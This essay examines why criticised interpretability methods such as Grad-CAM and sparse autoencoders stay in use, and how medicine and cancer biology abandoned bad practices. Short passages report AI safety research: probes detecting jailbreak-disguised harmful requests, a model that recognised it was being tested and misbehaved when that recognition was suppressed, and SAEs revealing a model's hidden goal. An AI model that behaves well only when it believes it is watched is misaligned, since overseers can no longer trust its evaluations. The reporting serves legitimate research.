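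*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, has a section on when not to use LIME and explains that LIME's results depend on how it generates its samples. The guide also criticises LIME because its scores, unlike SHAP's, don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. This property, called completeness, is one of the two that make the impossibility theorem apply to SHAP. A reader who avoids LIME because of its sampling could therefore choose SHAP for a property that exposes it to a different criticism.

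The review of food research also discusses noisy saliency maps and how SHAP values change with the baseline. So at least the people who write the field's reviews knew about these criticisms by 2025, but most image studies in the field still used Grad-CAM.

Knowing more seems to help only a little. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine learning experience had less confidence in the explanations and in the model, but the correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation. One participant with four years' experience looked at scrambled charts and saw no "red flags". Suh and colleagues found that papers citing an older critique of untested explanations were no more likely than others to include a human evaluation.

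These studies measured experience and citations, but not whether anyone had read and understood a critique. Someone may also have read a general warning that saliency maps can mislead without learning that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class. They would need to know this before using such a map to explain a diagnosis.

### The case for carrying on

An informed researcher could defend continued use, which the explanations so far have treated as a mistake. One reason is that the critiques have also needed correction. Someone who abandoned Guided Backpropagation in 2018 because critics said it ignored the weights would have acted on a claim they later withdrew. Researchers still disagree about how to rank methods with randomisation tests, so a researcher can wait for the dispute to settle without ignoring the evidence.

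Someone who uses a criticised method could also say that a criticism of one version may not apply to hers. Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet. Signed Integrated Gradients scores passed the test that unsigned ones had failed, and only some versions of LRP converge to the same map for every class. If she followed a general warning against "saliency maps", she would give up methods that work for her network.

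Next, she argues that every alternative has faults too, and that the faults of an old method are at least known. Draelos and Carin worked out exactly which networks make Grad-CAM's averaging harmless. The Grad-CAM library now lists 18 alternatives to the original method, and most have probably had much less scrutiny. As long as researchers can't measure faithfulness well, switching to a newer method may replace a fault she can allow for with one that nobody has found yet. Switching would also make her maps harder to compare with earlier work.

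An unfaithful saliency map can do little harm if the engineer using it checks whatever it suggests. Suppose she draws maps for 100 networks, and 20 of the maps highlight a suspicious object. For each of these, she edits the object out of some images and counts how many predictions change. She confirms a fault in five networks. She loses some time on the 15 false alarms, but the five faults are real even if the maps are unreliable, because her evidence for them comes from the edited images.

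I would be wrong to extend this defence to the other 80 networks, and so would she, since nothing has tested them.

Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted faults showed that a map with nothing suspicious in it is poor evidence that a network is sound. The defence therefore covers people who use maps to find problems, but not people who use them to rule problems out, such as an alignment researcher who wants assurance that a model has no hidden fault.

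If most continued use were reasonable in this way, authors would name the variant they used, limit what they concluded from the map and check the map by other means. Some do, such as Tang and colleagues, who covered parts of their images as well as drawing Guided Grad-CAM maps. But most of the vision transformer papers that Wall and colleagues read gave no clear source or justification for their version of Grad-CAM. Many of their authors may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, or may have wanted only an illustration, but readers can't tell.

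### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence shows most clearly that the law can't be the reason for most heatmaps in research articles. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation either, because some introductory material includes warnings and researchers publish unexplained Grad-CAM maps even at NeurIPS.

People may keep using a tool because its pictures are convincing or because its software is easy to use, but these explanations are hard to separate because popularity itself makes people trust a tool. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' study thought SHAP "must be doing something right" because it was publicly available. Another said they didn't fully understand SHAP values but accepted them partly because the tool was popular. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing everyone the same charts and telling only half of them that the tool is widely used.

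Easy software, publication pressure and ignorance would all lead to the same kind of paper, with a heatmap, a citation of the library or the original method, and no test, so counting more of these papers won't show which cause matters most. Researchers might be able to tell by studying how authors respond to changes in the software. Libraries keep dated records of their versions, so researchers could check whether authors switched from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM once the same library offered both, on networks where the two methods differ. If authors didn't switch, the effort of switching was probably not what held them back. If a prominent warning in the documentation then changed what they did, ignorance would be the more likely cause. Otherwise, it would more likely be publication pressure or habit.

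Well-informed researchers may keep using a criticised method because they are under pressure to publish or because their use of it is reasonable, but what they write should differ. A researcher with good reasons loses little by stating them, while one who only needs a figure has no reason to mention the critique. Reading papers that cite the sanity checks but still use a method that failed them would therefore help to distinguish the two explanations, provided that the reader recorded what each author concluded from the saliency map.

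## Have newer interpretability methods met the same fate?

Like saliency maps, newer methods can give convincing explanations of a network that has learned nothing. But researchers reacted much faster to problems with one of them, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs in March 2025, about a year and a half after the method became popular, because simpler tools did better in tests. Other teams still use SAEs, and in October 2026 one of the field's pioneers questioned the evidence that had made them seem necessary.

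### Attention weights and probes

In 2019 researchers were already arguing about how to explain language models. Many of these models used attention, which gives each word $i$ in a text a weight $\alpha_i$ and uses the weights to average the words' internal vectors $h_i$:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

People often printed attention weights as a heatmap over the text and assumed that the words with the largest weights explained the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. For example, if a network has already blended the whole sentence into every word's vector so thoroughly that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both (1, 2), their weighted average is (1, 2) whether the weights are (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9).

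Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A network learns its attention weights together with all its other weights, so changing them for one input at a time doesn't produce a model that anyone would train. They instead trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions using different attention weights. A simpler model did worse with these weights than with the original ones, so the original weights held some real information, even if they weren't the only possible explanation.

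The other argument concerned probes, which are small classifiers that predict something, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. High accuracy may mean that the network represents parts of speech, or only that the probe is good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. Suppose two probes both reach 97% on parts of speech, but the first gets 93% on the random labels and the second 71%. The second, with a selectivity of 26 points, is much better evidence about the network than the first, which has a selectivity of 4 points and could have memorised most of its answers.

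### Why researchers adopted sparse autoencoders

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to study, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by packing several into the same neurons.

A network with two neurons can represent three features as the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart. Each neuron's activity depends on more than one feature, so neither neuron can be interpreted on its own. But if only the first feature is present, the dot products of the neurons' activity with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which still identifies the feature. If the first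 two features occur together, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so both features come out at half strength. Representing more features than there are neurons therefore works best when the features rarely occur together.

An SAE tries to undo the packing. It takes a layer's activity $x$, computes a much longer list of numbers $z$, called latents, and rebuilds the activity from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

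In the standard version, training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on active latents:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active at a time. In the example, an SAE with three latents could learn the three directions, turn the activity (1, 0) into the latent values (1, 0, 0), and turn those back into (1, 0). Researchers then read the texts that activate each latent most strongly and try to describe what it responds to.

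SAEs appeal to alignment researchers because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks many people saw them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. Interest grew quickly after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. DeepMind's team then spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues recall hoping that SAEs would give them an interpretable version of any activity in a model.

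### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the 2018 randomisation tests to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To score the latents, they had a language model describe each one from texts that activated it, then tested whether the description predicted which other texts would activate it. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones.

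An SAE trained on a random network can find a latent that responds to "dog", because each word enters the network as its own vector. A language model can then describe that latent perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about language. High scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features a trained network computes. The result is weaker evidence against the latents themselves, since some latents in trained networks respond to more abstract things than single words.

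### Losing to a simpler tool

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that read SAE latents with ordinary classifiers that read a model's activity directly. They used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and made the task harder with few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but having them as an option did not consistently improve results for a researcher who chose the most promising method for each dataset.

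SAEs also seemed good at revealing flaws in datasets, until the team found that simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early results repeatedly disappeared when the team tried harder to find a strong baseline, which the team found discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

DeepMind's report, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, followed in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. A jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) can disguise such a request. A harmless request can also contain alarming words, as when someone quotes a dangerous instruction and asks only how many words it has. The training set had 4,046 prompts and included four kinds of jailbreak. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets,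 with two jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

A dense probe used all the activity at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, while sparse probes used between one and 50 SAE latents. The team expected the sparse probes to do better on the new prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. But the dense probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new prompts. Probes with a single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents did almost as well as the dense probe on familiar prompts, but fell further behind on new ones.

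To give SAEs a fair chance, the team further trained its published SAEs on the model's replies in conversations, which they had not learned from before. This helped, but not enough. The sparse probes' one success was revealing formatting quirks, such as a closing bracket, that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. The team removed these quirks before comparing the probes. It notes that this slightly favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have relied on them.

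The team changed its priorities for several reasons, not because of a single experiment. One member explained in the comments that SAEs had also failed on other tasks, such as making a model forget something, and had known faults, such as missing some features. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay from Stanford, also mentions that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

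Marks objected that DeepMind's experiment did not test whether SAEs describe a model well. Even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, probes that used a few of its latents might not generalise better than dense probes. Another reader added that dense probes are hard to beat when the labels are clean, because an SAE computes its latents from the activity and so they can't contain more information about harmful intent than the activity does. Marks also argued that using a probe purely as a classifier involves no interpretation, so its success should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general more than of SAEs.

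According to Marks, a better test would require someone to understand the latents. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues used a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies, partly by relying on gender. They removed the latents that seemed to concern gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. This approach only works if the latents mean roughly what people think they mean. But later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also did well, and Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive.

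Marks is right that the probing results don't settle how accurately SAEs describe a model. But they do refute the DeepMind team's own prediction that SAE latents would lead to more robust classifiers. The team member replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that the size of the gap suggested SAEs had not found the right concepts. That is reasonable, although the team also acknowledged that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

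### DeepMind's change of strategy

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced a broader change. Their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would measure its progress by performance on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a real safety problem. They gave an example from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's internal activity, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than simpler ways of finding such a direction.

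*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also explains why the team had learned so little from its early work on SAEs. The team had mostly tried to reduce reconstruction error without using more latents. But nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE could help to catch a model lying, so even halving it would not have shown whether SAEs were becoming more useful. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

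Some readers thought the team was drawing the wrong lesson. One commented that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources, so if it has to compete with methods that need fewer and ignore a model's internals, only the work that performs best on the task will survive, even if it explains nothing. These are good reasons for some researchers to work without an immediate use in mind, and Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do open-ended research. But they don't help anyone decide whether a particular method is finding real features.

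At DeepMind, Nanda and colleagues still call SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used them to uncover a model's hidden goal and to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Anthropic also continued to build on the idea. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) starts from superposition and splits a small network into learned features to study how its parts interact. As late as November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) listed SAEs and similar learned features first among the foundations of current interpretability tools.

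Most of these uses are not persistence in the sense used for saliency maps, because a researcher who gets an idea from an SAE and then tests it by other means is not relying on anything the critics have refuted. A researcher would be persisting if they presented high description scores as proof of having found a network's true features, without comparing them with a random network's scores. Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers do that.

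### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard software reported activity related to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests without correcting for the number that some gave a positive result by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux and colleagues first posted in December 2025, argues that interpretability has a similar problem.

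They demonstrated it on BERT, a language model, with its weights randomised. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and summarised the activity at each layer as a set of components. Some components correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. In a test of 600 combinations of layer and component, about 30 would pass that threshold by chance. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, presumably because words like "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activity in a random network.

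Méloux and colleagues call this the easy case, because a standard correction would remove the chance correlations. They distinguish four ways for an explanation to go wrong:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices | A different random seed gives a different explanation |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | Someone describes a sharply curved function with a straight line |
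| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both reproduce the behaviour |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement concerns something else | A probe can read sentiment from a network, so someone concludes that the network uses it |

They consider non-identifiability the deepest of these problems. Suppose a network sends the same signal along two routes, A and B, and answers "yes" if either is active. Deleting one route changes nothing, because the other is enough. A researcher who looks for the smallest part of the network that still gives the right answers may find A alone or B alone, depending on where she starts. More data of the same kind won't help her choose. She learns more by deleting both routes at once, which changes the answer, and she should report both explanations, not just the one she found first.

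Researchers can avoid many false discoveries by running the same analysis on a null model. Méloux and colleagues suggest several kinds besides a fully random network. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block's learned weights matter. Rotating a layer's activity at random keeps all its information but mixes the neurons together, so a finding about individual neurons should disappear. A partly trained copy can show whether the finding depends on the rest of the training. These checks can take little compute, since the smallest possible p-value with $B$ null models is $1/(B+1)$, and 20 are therefore enough to get below 0.05. When they tried such a test on probes, it removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

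Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because it shows that a finding depends on training but not that the explanation is correct. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the saliency tests also applies here. A faithful method may rightly give similar results for a trained network and a random one, so the choice of null model matters. The paper doesn't require null models for exploratory work, which is the use of SAEs that DeepMind still recommends, but it does require them for tests of usefulness. For example, if subtracting a direction from a model's activity changes its behaviour, researchers should check that subtracting a random direction of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

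### Doubts about superposition itself

This criticism left open whether neurons are as confusing as SAE researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that they are not, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies how models work, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented superposition in an image classifier called InceptionV1.

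The 2020 evidence was a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought this stored the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination, that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no second published example. His simpler explanation for the neuron that responded to both cats and cars is that it detects a V shape common to both.

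He attributes much of the remaining confusion to an old network design and weak tools. When he first studied InceptionV1, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After he improved the design and retrained the network, without changing its size or training data, he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He thinks many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started by detecting one thing and then came to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

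Cammarata also reports preliminary results for Qwen3-32B, a language model. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron in a small model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

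*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture.

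Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) soon ran more detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They measured how many neurons a model needs at once. The model they tested sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

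*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) noted that this figure came from a single model and left out one expert that is always active. Including that expert raises the share to about 18%. The researchers then tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A complete explanation of one prediction could therefore still be far too long for a person to read, even if each neuron is easy to describe, a claim the researchers have yet to test.

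Shone and Dunlap partly support Cammarata. They studied what neurons add to a model's output, not only what activates them. One neuron responded to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a single fact usually meant changing many neurons.

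In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream instead, the shared channel that carries information between layers, where the need for compression is greater. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while SAEs remain useful for studying that channel. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and would like to see results for jailbreaks and nonsense. Such results matter for safety because researchers most need explanations when a model meets something unusual.

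SAEs also depend on the assumption that features are directions that a network can scale and add together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one direction that made a language model do four different tasks when he added it at four different strengths. He also found two directions that each produced one task, but produced an unrelated third task when he added them together. These results show that the assumption can fail in ordinary language models, but not what directions usually do, because he trained these directions to have these effects.

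Cammarata makes a strong case that the field accepted one famous example too readily. The case for superposition never depended on that example alone, because researchers had also built small artificial networks that clearly pack features together. Those networks show that packing can happen, but not how common it is in large models. The low scores from 2023 were also weak evidence for superposition, because researchers may fail to understand a neuron for many reasons, including poor tools. Cammarata's own evidence has a similar weakness, since it relies on judgements about whether a neuron's functions are related, and people who expect a tidy explanation may be too quick to see a relation. Tigges and colleagues usefully included random directions as a baseline, but running the same descriptions on a random network would be a separate test.

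### Was the response faster?

The dates suggest that researchers reacted sooner to the problems with SAEs than to those with saliency maps:

| | Introduced | Early evidence against it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2014 | 2018 | Losing attention in brain imaging by 2023, but still in use |
| SAEs for language models | 2023 | Early 2025 | DeepMind cut back in March 2025, but others still used them in late 2026 |
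| Superposition in InceptionV1 | 2020 | October 2026 | Several tests by the end of November 2026, but no agreement |

This comparison is too favourable to the SAE researchers, because it sets one expert team's decision against the habits of thousands of people who apply saliency maps in medicine and elsewhere. Attribution specialists also reacted quickly, and by 2019 had published a new method designed to pass the sanity checks. Doctors and other users were slower. Few users of that kind have adopted SAEs so far, so nobody knows how quickly they would abandon them.

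One possible reason for the difference is that fewer people work on mechanistic interpretability. Wiblin puts the number in the hundreds, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the pragmatic branch has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Suh and colleagues, by comparison, found more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI. In a small field, researchers hear about failures quickly, and one team's decision matters more. But a small field can also help a method survive. A reader who had been sceptical for years blamed a "genius worship culture" for how long the ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability had dominated.

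SAE researchers also had a measure that both supporters and critics could accept, which was how well a probe detects harmful requests in new prompts. A dense probe beat the SAE probes on this measure. Saliency maps have no equally clear test. However, a shared measure helps only if it is a good one. Before 2025, SAE researchers had agreed on reconstruction error, and better scores on it had made the method seem to be progressing.

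Researchers may be easier to believe when they criticise their own work. DeepMind had published a large set of SAEs, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan helped to write both its negative report and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The shared authors make the two results less independent than they look, but nobody could dismiss the results as attacks by rivals. Someone thanked Nanda for announcing the change of strategy in public because "Most people pivot quietly." Saliency maps also had critics who had worked on them. Been Kim helped to develop SmoothGrad and then to write "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", but saliency maps continued to spread. Unlike the saliency critics, DeepMind's researchers were among the main users of the method they criticised, so they could act on the results themselves.

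DeepMind's researchers also had a better alternative in dense probes, which were familiar, more accurate and took little compute. Someone who gives up Grad-CAM, by contrast, has to choose among many alternatives that nobody can rank with confidence. The researchers didn't think their material would make a good paper, but they could publish it as a blog post.

Comparing SAEs with superposition gives a rough idea of which of these reasons mattered most. The same small field studied superposition, and Cammarata, who questioned the evidence for it, had helped to present that evidence. Yet Cammarata's essay appeared more than six years after *Zoom In*. Until recently, researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a neuron has one job or several, and no simpler method was beating the ones that assumed superposition. A clear test and a ready replacement therefore probably did more to speed up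 the response to SAEs than the size of the field or the honesty of its members, although two cases are too few to be sure.

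## What has made other sciences abandon bad methods faster?

People in other fields have tried publishing evidence against bad methods, teaching, bans, compulsory checks, new software settings and rewards for admitting mistakes. The best evidence comes from medicine, where randomised trials show that teaching doctors and giving them feedback on their own records modestly reduces low-value care. Compulsory checks keep faulty data out of the journal that imposes them, but much of it then appears in other journals. Changing a default setting in software probably works too, but in the best-documented case experts recommended the same change in the same year, so their recommendation may explain some of the effect. The evidence is weakest for changing researchers' rewards.

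### Is publishing the evidence enough?

Doctors often learn that a standard treatment doesn't work. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,017 trials from the *Lancet* and two leading American journals. Of the 1,644 trials that tested a practice already in use, 396 showed it was no better than an older or simpler alternative, which the researchers call a medical reversal. For example, national guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more side effects.

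A single trial can be wrong, and later systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or nobody had done one. The list also doesn't show whether doctors stopped using the 396 practices.

American intensive care units were slow to abandon tight control of patients' blood sugar. A 2001 trial suggested that patients did better under tight control, but a larger trial in 2009, NICE-SUGAR, found that it increased deaths. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) compared practice before and after each trial. The study used records of more than 300,000 patients in 113 American units, according to the American College of Physicians' summary, *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015). Control gradually tightened after the first trial and changed little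 after the second. Units in Australia and New Zealand had much less to change. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that they had never adopted tight control, although the recommendations of the time favoured it.

Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, found 39 studies that measured what happened to a clinical practice after evidence against it appeared. In 26 of these, nobody had done anything further to discourage the practice, and its use still fell in 23 of those 26. Taken at face value, this suggests that publishing evidence against a practice is usually enough to reduce its use.

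There are several reasons to be cautious about that figure. Six of the 26 studies were about hormone therapy for menopause, which doctors abandoned quickly after one large trial. Drug companies also spent less on promoting it, which may have sped up the decline. Researchers may prefer to study practices that have visibly changed. And a practice can decline but remain common. For example, many patients with stable chest pain still had their arteries widened after a trial had found no benefit.

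Official warnings have not always changed medical practice. American doctors kept prescribing the stomach drug cisapride just as often after the Food and Drug Administration put its most serious kind of warning on the label. In Britain, "do not do" recommendations from the national guidance body had no measurable effect on two of the practices they covered.

In several of the successful cases, doctors had an obvious substitute. As they prescribed fewer alpha-blockers for high blood pressure, they prescribed more of the other drugs that treat it. Similarly, DeepMind's researchers could go back to dense probes when sparse autoencoders gave disappointing results.

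### Teaching, feedback and withdrawal

Randomised trials give a better idea of cause, because the doctors in the comparison group see the same publications and news. Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, gathered 140 trials of ways to reduce unhelpful tests and treatments. More than half of them were about antibiotics. In audit and feedback, doctors receive a report on their own practice, often compared with a standard or with their colleagues. These are some of the pooled results, with 95% confidence intervals:

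| Intervention | Trials | Change in low-value care | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating doctors | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Educating doctors, with audit and feedback | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
| The same, and educating patients | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

If 20 patients in 100 would otherwise get a useless prescription, a 23% reduction means about 15 still get one. Education alone may have no effect, since its interval includes zero.

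The table's rows come from different trials and their intervals overlap, so they are weak evidence that each added component helps. *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?* (Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 121 trials, many of which probably also appear in the newer review. In the 73 trials with suitable data, low-value care typically fell by 17 percentage points more than under usual care. The figure was 15 for single interventions and 20 for combinations, a small difference given how widely the results varied.

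Active efforts look more effective in less rigorous studies. *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services* (Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 131 articles on an American campaign that publishes lists of practices for doctors to question. Active interventions based on the lists achieved their aim 65% of the time, compared with 13% for circulating the lists alone. But only 17% of the studies had a control group, so some of the successes may have been declines that had already begun. Nationally, the campaign doesn't seem to have achieved much. Don McCanne, a doctor who writes for an advocacy group, quotes a study of more than 21 million Medicare patients in which low-value care fell only slightly from 2014 to 2018.

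Withdrawing a treatment from sale works far better. In the review by Niven and colleagues, use fell in all 13 studies of an active intervention, and in nine of these the intervention was the withdrawal of a drug. Seven of the nine concerned the painkiller rofecoxib, so the nine studies cover only a few separate withdrawals. In the clearest example, reports of harm did not change how often doctors prescribed the related diet drugs fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, but withdrawal did. Nobody randomised these withdrawals, but there is little doubt that they reduced use, because doctors can't easily prescribe a drug that is no longer sold.

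*Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* followed 1,150 admissions for septic shock at a London hospital between 2005 and 2013. Doctors gave steroids less often after a disappointing trial. They stopped giving a form of activated protein C completely after it had a disappointing trial and was withdrawn from the market. This fits the idea that evidence reduces a treatment's use and withdrawal ends it, though one hospital and two drugs can't establish that.

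The randomised trials provide little evidence about how to end a practice completely. In 93% of the 121 trials that Heus and colleagues reviewed, the aim was to reduce a practice rather than end it, since antibiotics, for example, are often the right treatment. None tested regulation, hardly any tested payments, and only 12 checked whether the effect lasted. The trials may still be a fair guide to methods such as significance testing or Grad-CAM, which are also sound for some purposes and not for others.

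### A journal that checks the cells

Compulsory checks don't depend on researchers changing their minds. In 2007, after the biologist Roland Nardone called for action on misidentified cells, the editors of the *International Journal of Cancer* asked other leading journals to join them in requiring proof of the cells' identity. Fusenig, Capes-Davis and colleagues recall in *The need for a worldwide consensus for cell line authentication* (2017) that few replied, and that those who did thought reviewers and scientists were responsible. The journal went ahead alone, recommending DNA testing in 2010, requiring it from 2011 and enforcing the rule more strictly from 2012.

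The journal required authors who used human cell lines to show that they had tested them, or bought them from a reliable source, within the past four years. Staff checked every manuscript because many authors wrongly declared that they had used no cell lines. The journal sent back about 13% of submissions in 2011 and 17% to 18% in each of the next two years. The initial paperwork took roughly 240 extra hours over three years, not counting the time editors spent reading the documents.

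The editors had worried about losing good papers. About half of the manuscripts they returned in 2011 were never resubmitted. The resubmitted ones were slightly more likely than average to be accepted, and Fusenig and colleagues conclude from this that the journal lost nothing worth publishing. Their figures can't show that, because nobody assessed the manuscripts that weren't resubmitted.

To see whether the rule worked, they searched for articles that named HBL-100, a line known to be misidentified, in the title or abstract. They found only two in the journal between January 2010 and January 2016, both submitted before the rule. The line's use kept rising in other journals. This comparison makes it less likely that biologists had lost interest in the line, but it is based on very few articles. Publicity alone has sometimes worked too. TSU-Pr1, another misidentified line, became less common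 after researchers exposed the error in 2001, without any such rule.

Years later, the checks were still catching misidentified cell lines. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) covers 747 manuscripts that the journal considered for review between July 2018 and June 2021. About 65% arrived without valid documents, at least seven years after the journal began requiring them. Of the 4,138 human cell lines in these manuscripts, 216 (5.2%) were misidentified. The true number may be higher, because manuscript authors never supplied valid documents for about a quarter of the lines. The journal rejected 35 manuscripts for severe problems, six of them because the documents were clearly fake.

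No comparable figure exists from before the rule, so the 5.2% can't show whether misidentification has become rarer. The missing documents suggest that many laboratories still don't test their cells routinely. About 58% of the misidentified lines were already in a public database of problem lines, where any editor could have found them by searching for the name. The others were identified only through DNA tests.

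Souren and colleagues also followed up 63 manuscripts with serious cell problems. Other journals published 50 of them, and 45 still contained the bad data. The original journal's editors had told all the authors what was wrong, so ignorance can't explain these 45 papers. Thirty-two of them used cell lines for which no genuine stock exists, so the authors could not have fixed the problem by repeating the work with the right cells. In five cases the authors had renamed the cells.

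The rule therefore protects the journal's readers much more than it protects the field. If every journal enforced such a rule, authors couldn't avoid it by submitting elsewhere, but the other journals that have adopted one are less strict. The check also comes late, when authors have finished their experiments and have the most to lose. Souren and colleagues want funders to ask for proof before the work starts, as the US National Institutes of Health and Cancer Research UK already do.

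They also recommend that authors give each line's official identifier. Authors have to look this up in a database, which displays a warning if the line is known to be problematic. Papers with these identifiers contain fewer problematic lines, but careful authors may be more likely to include them.

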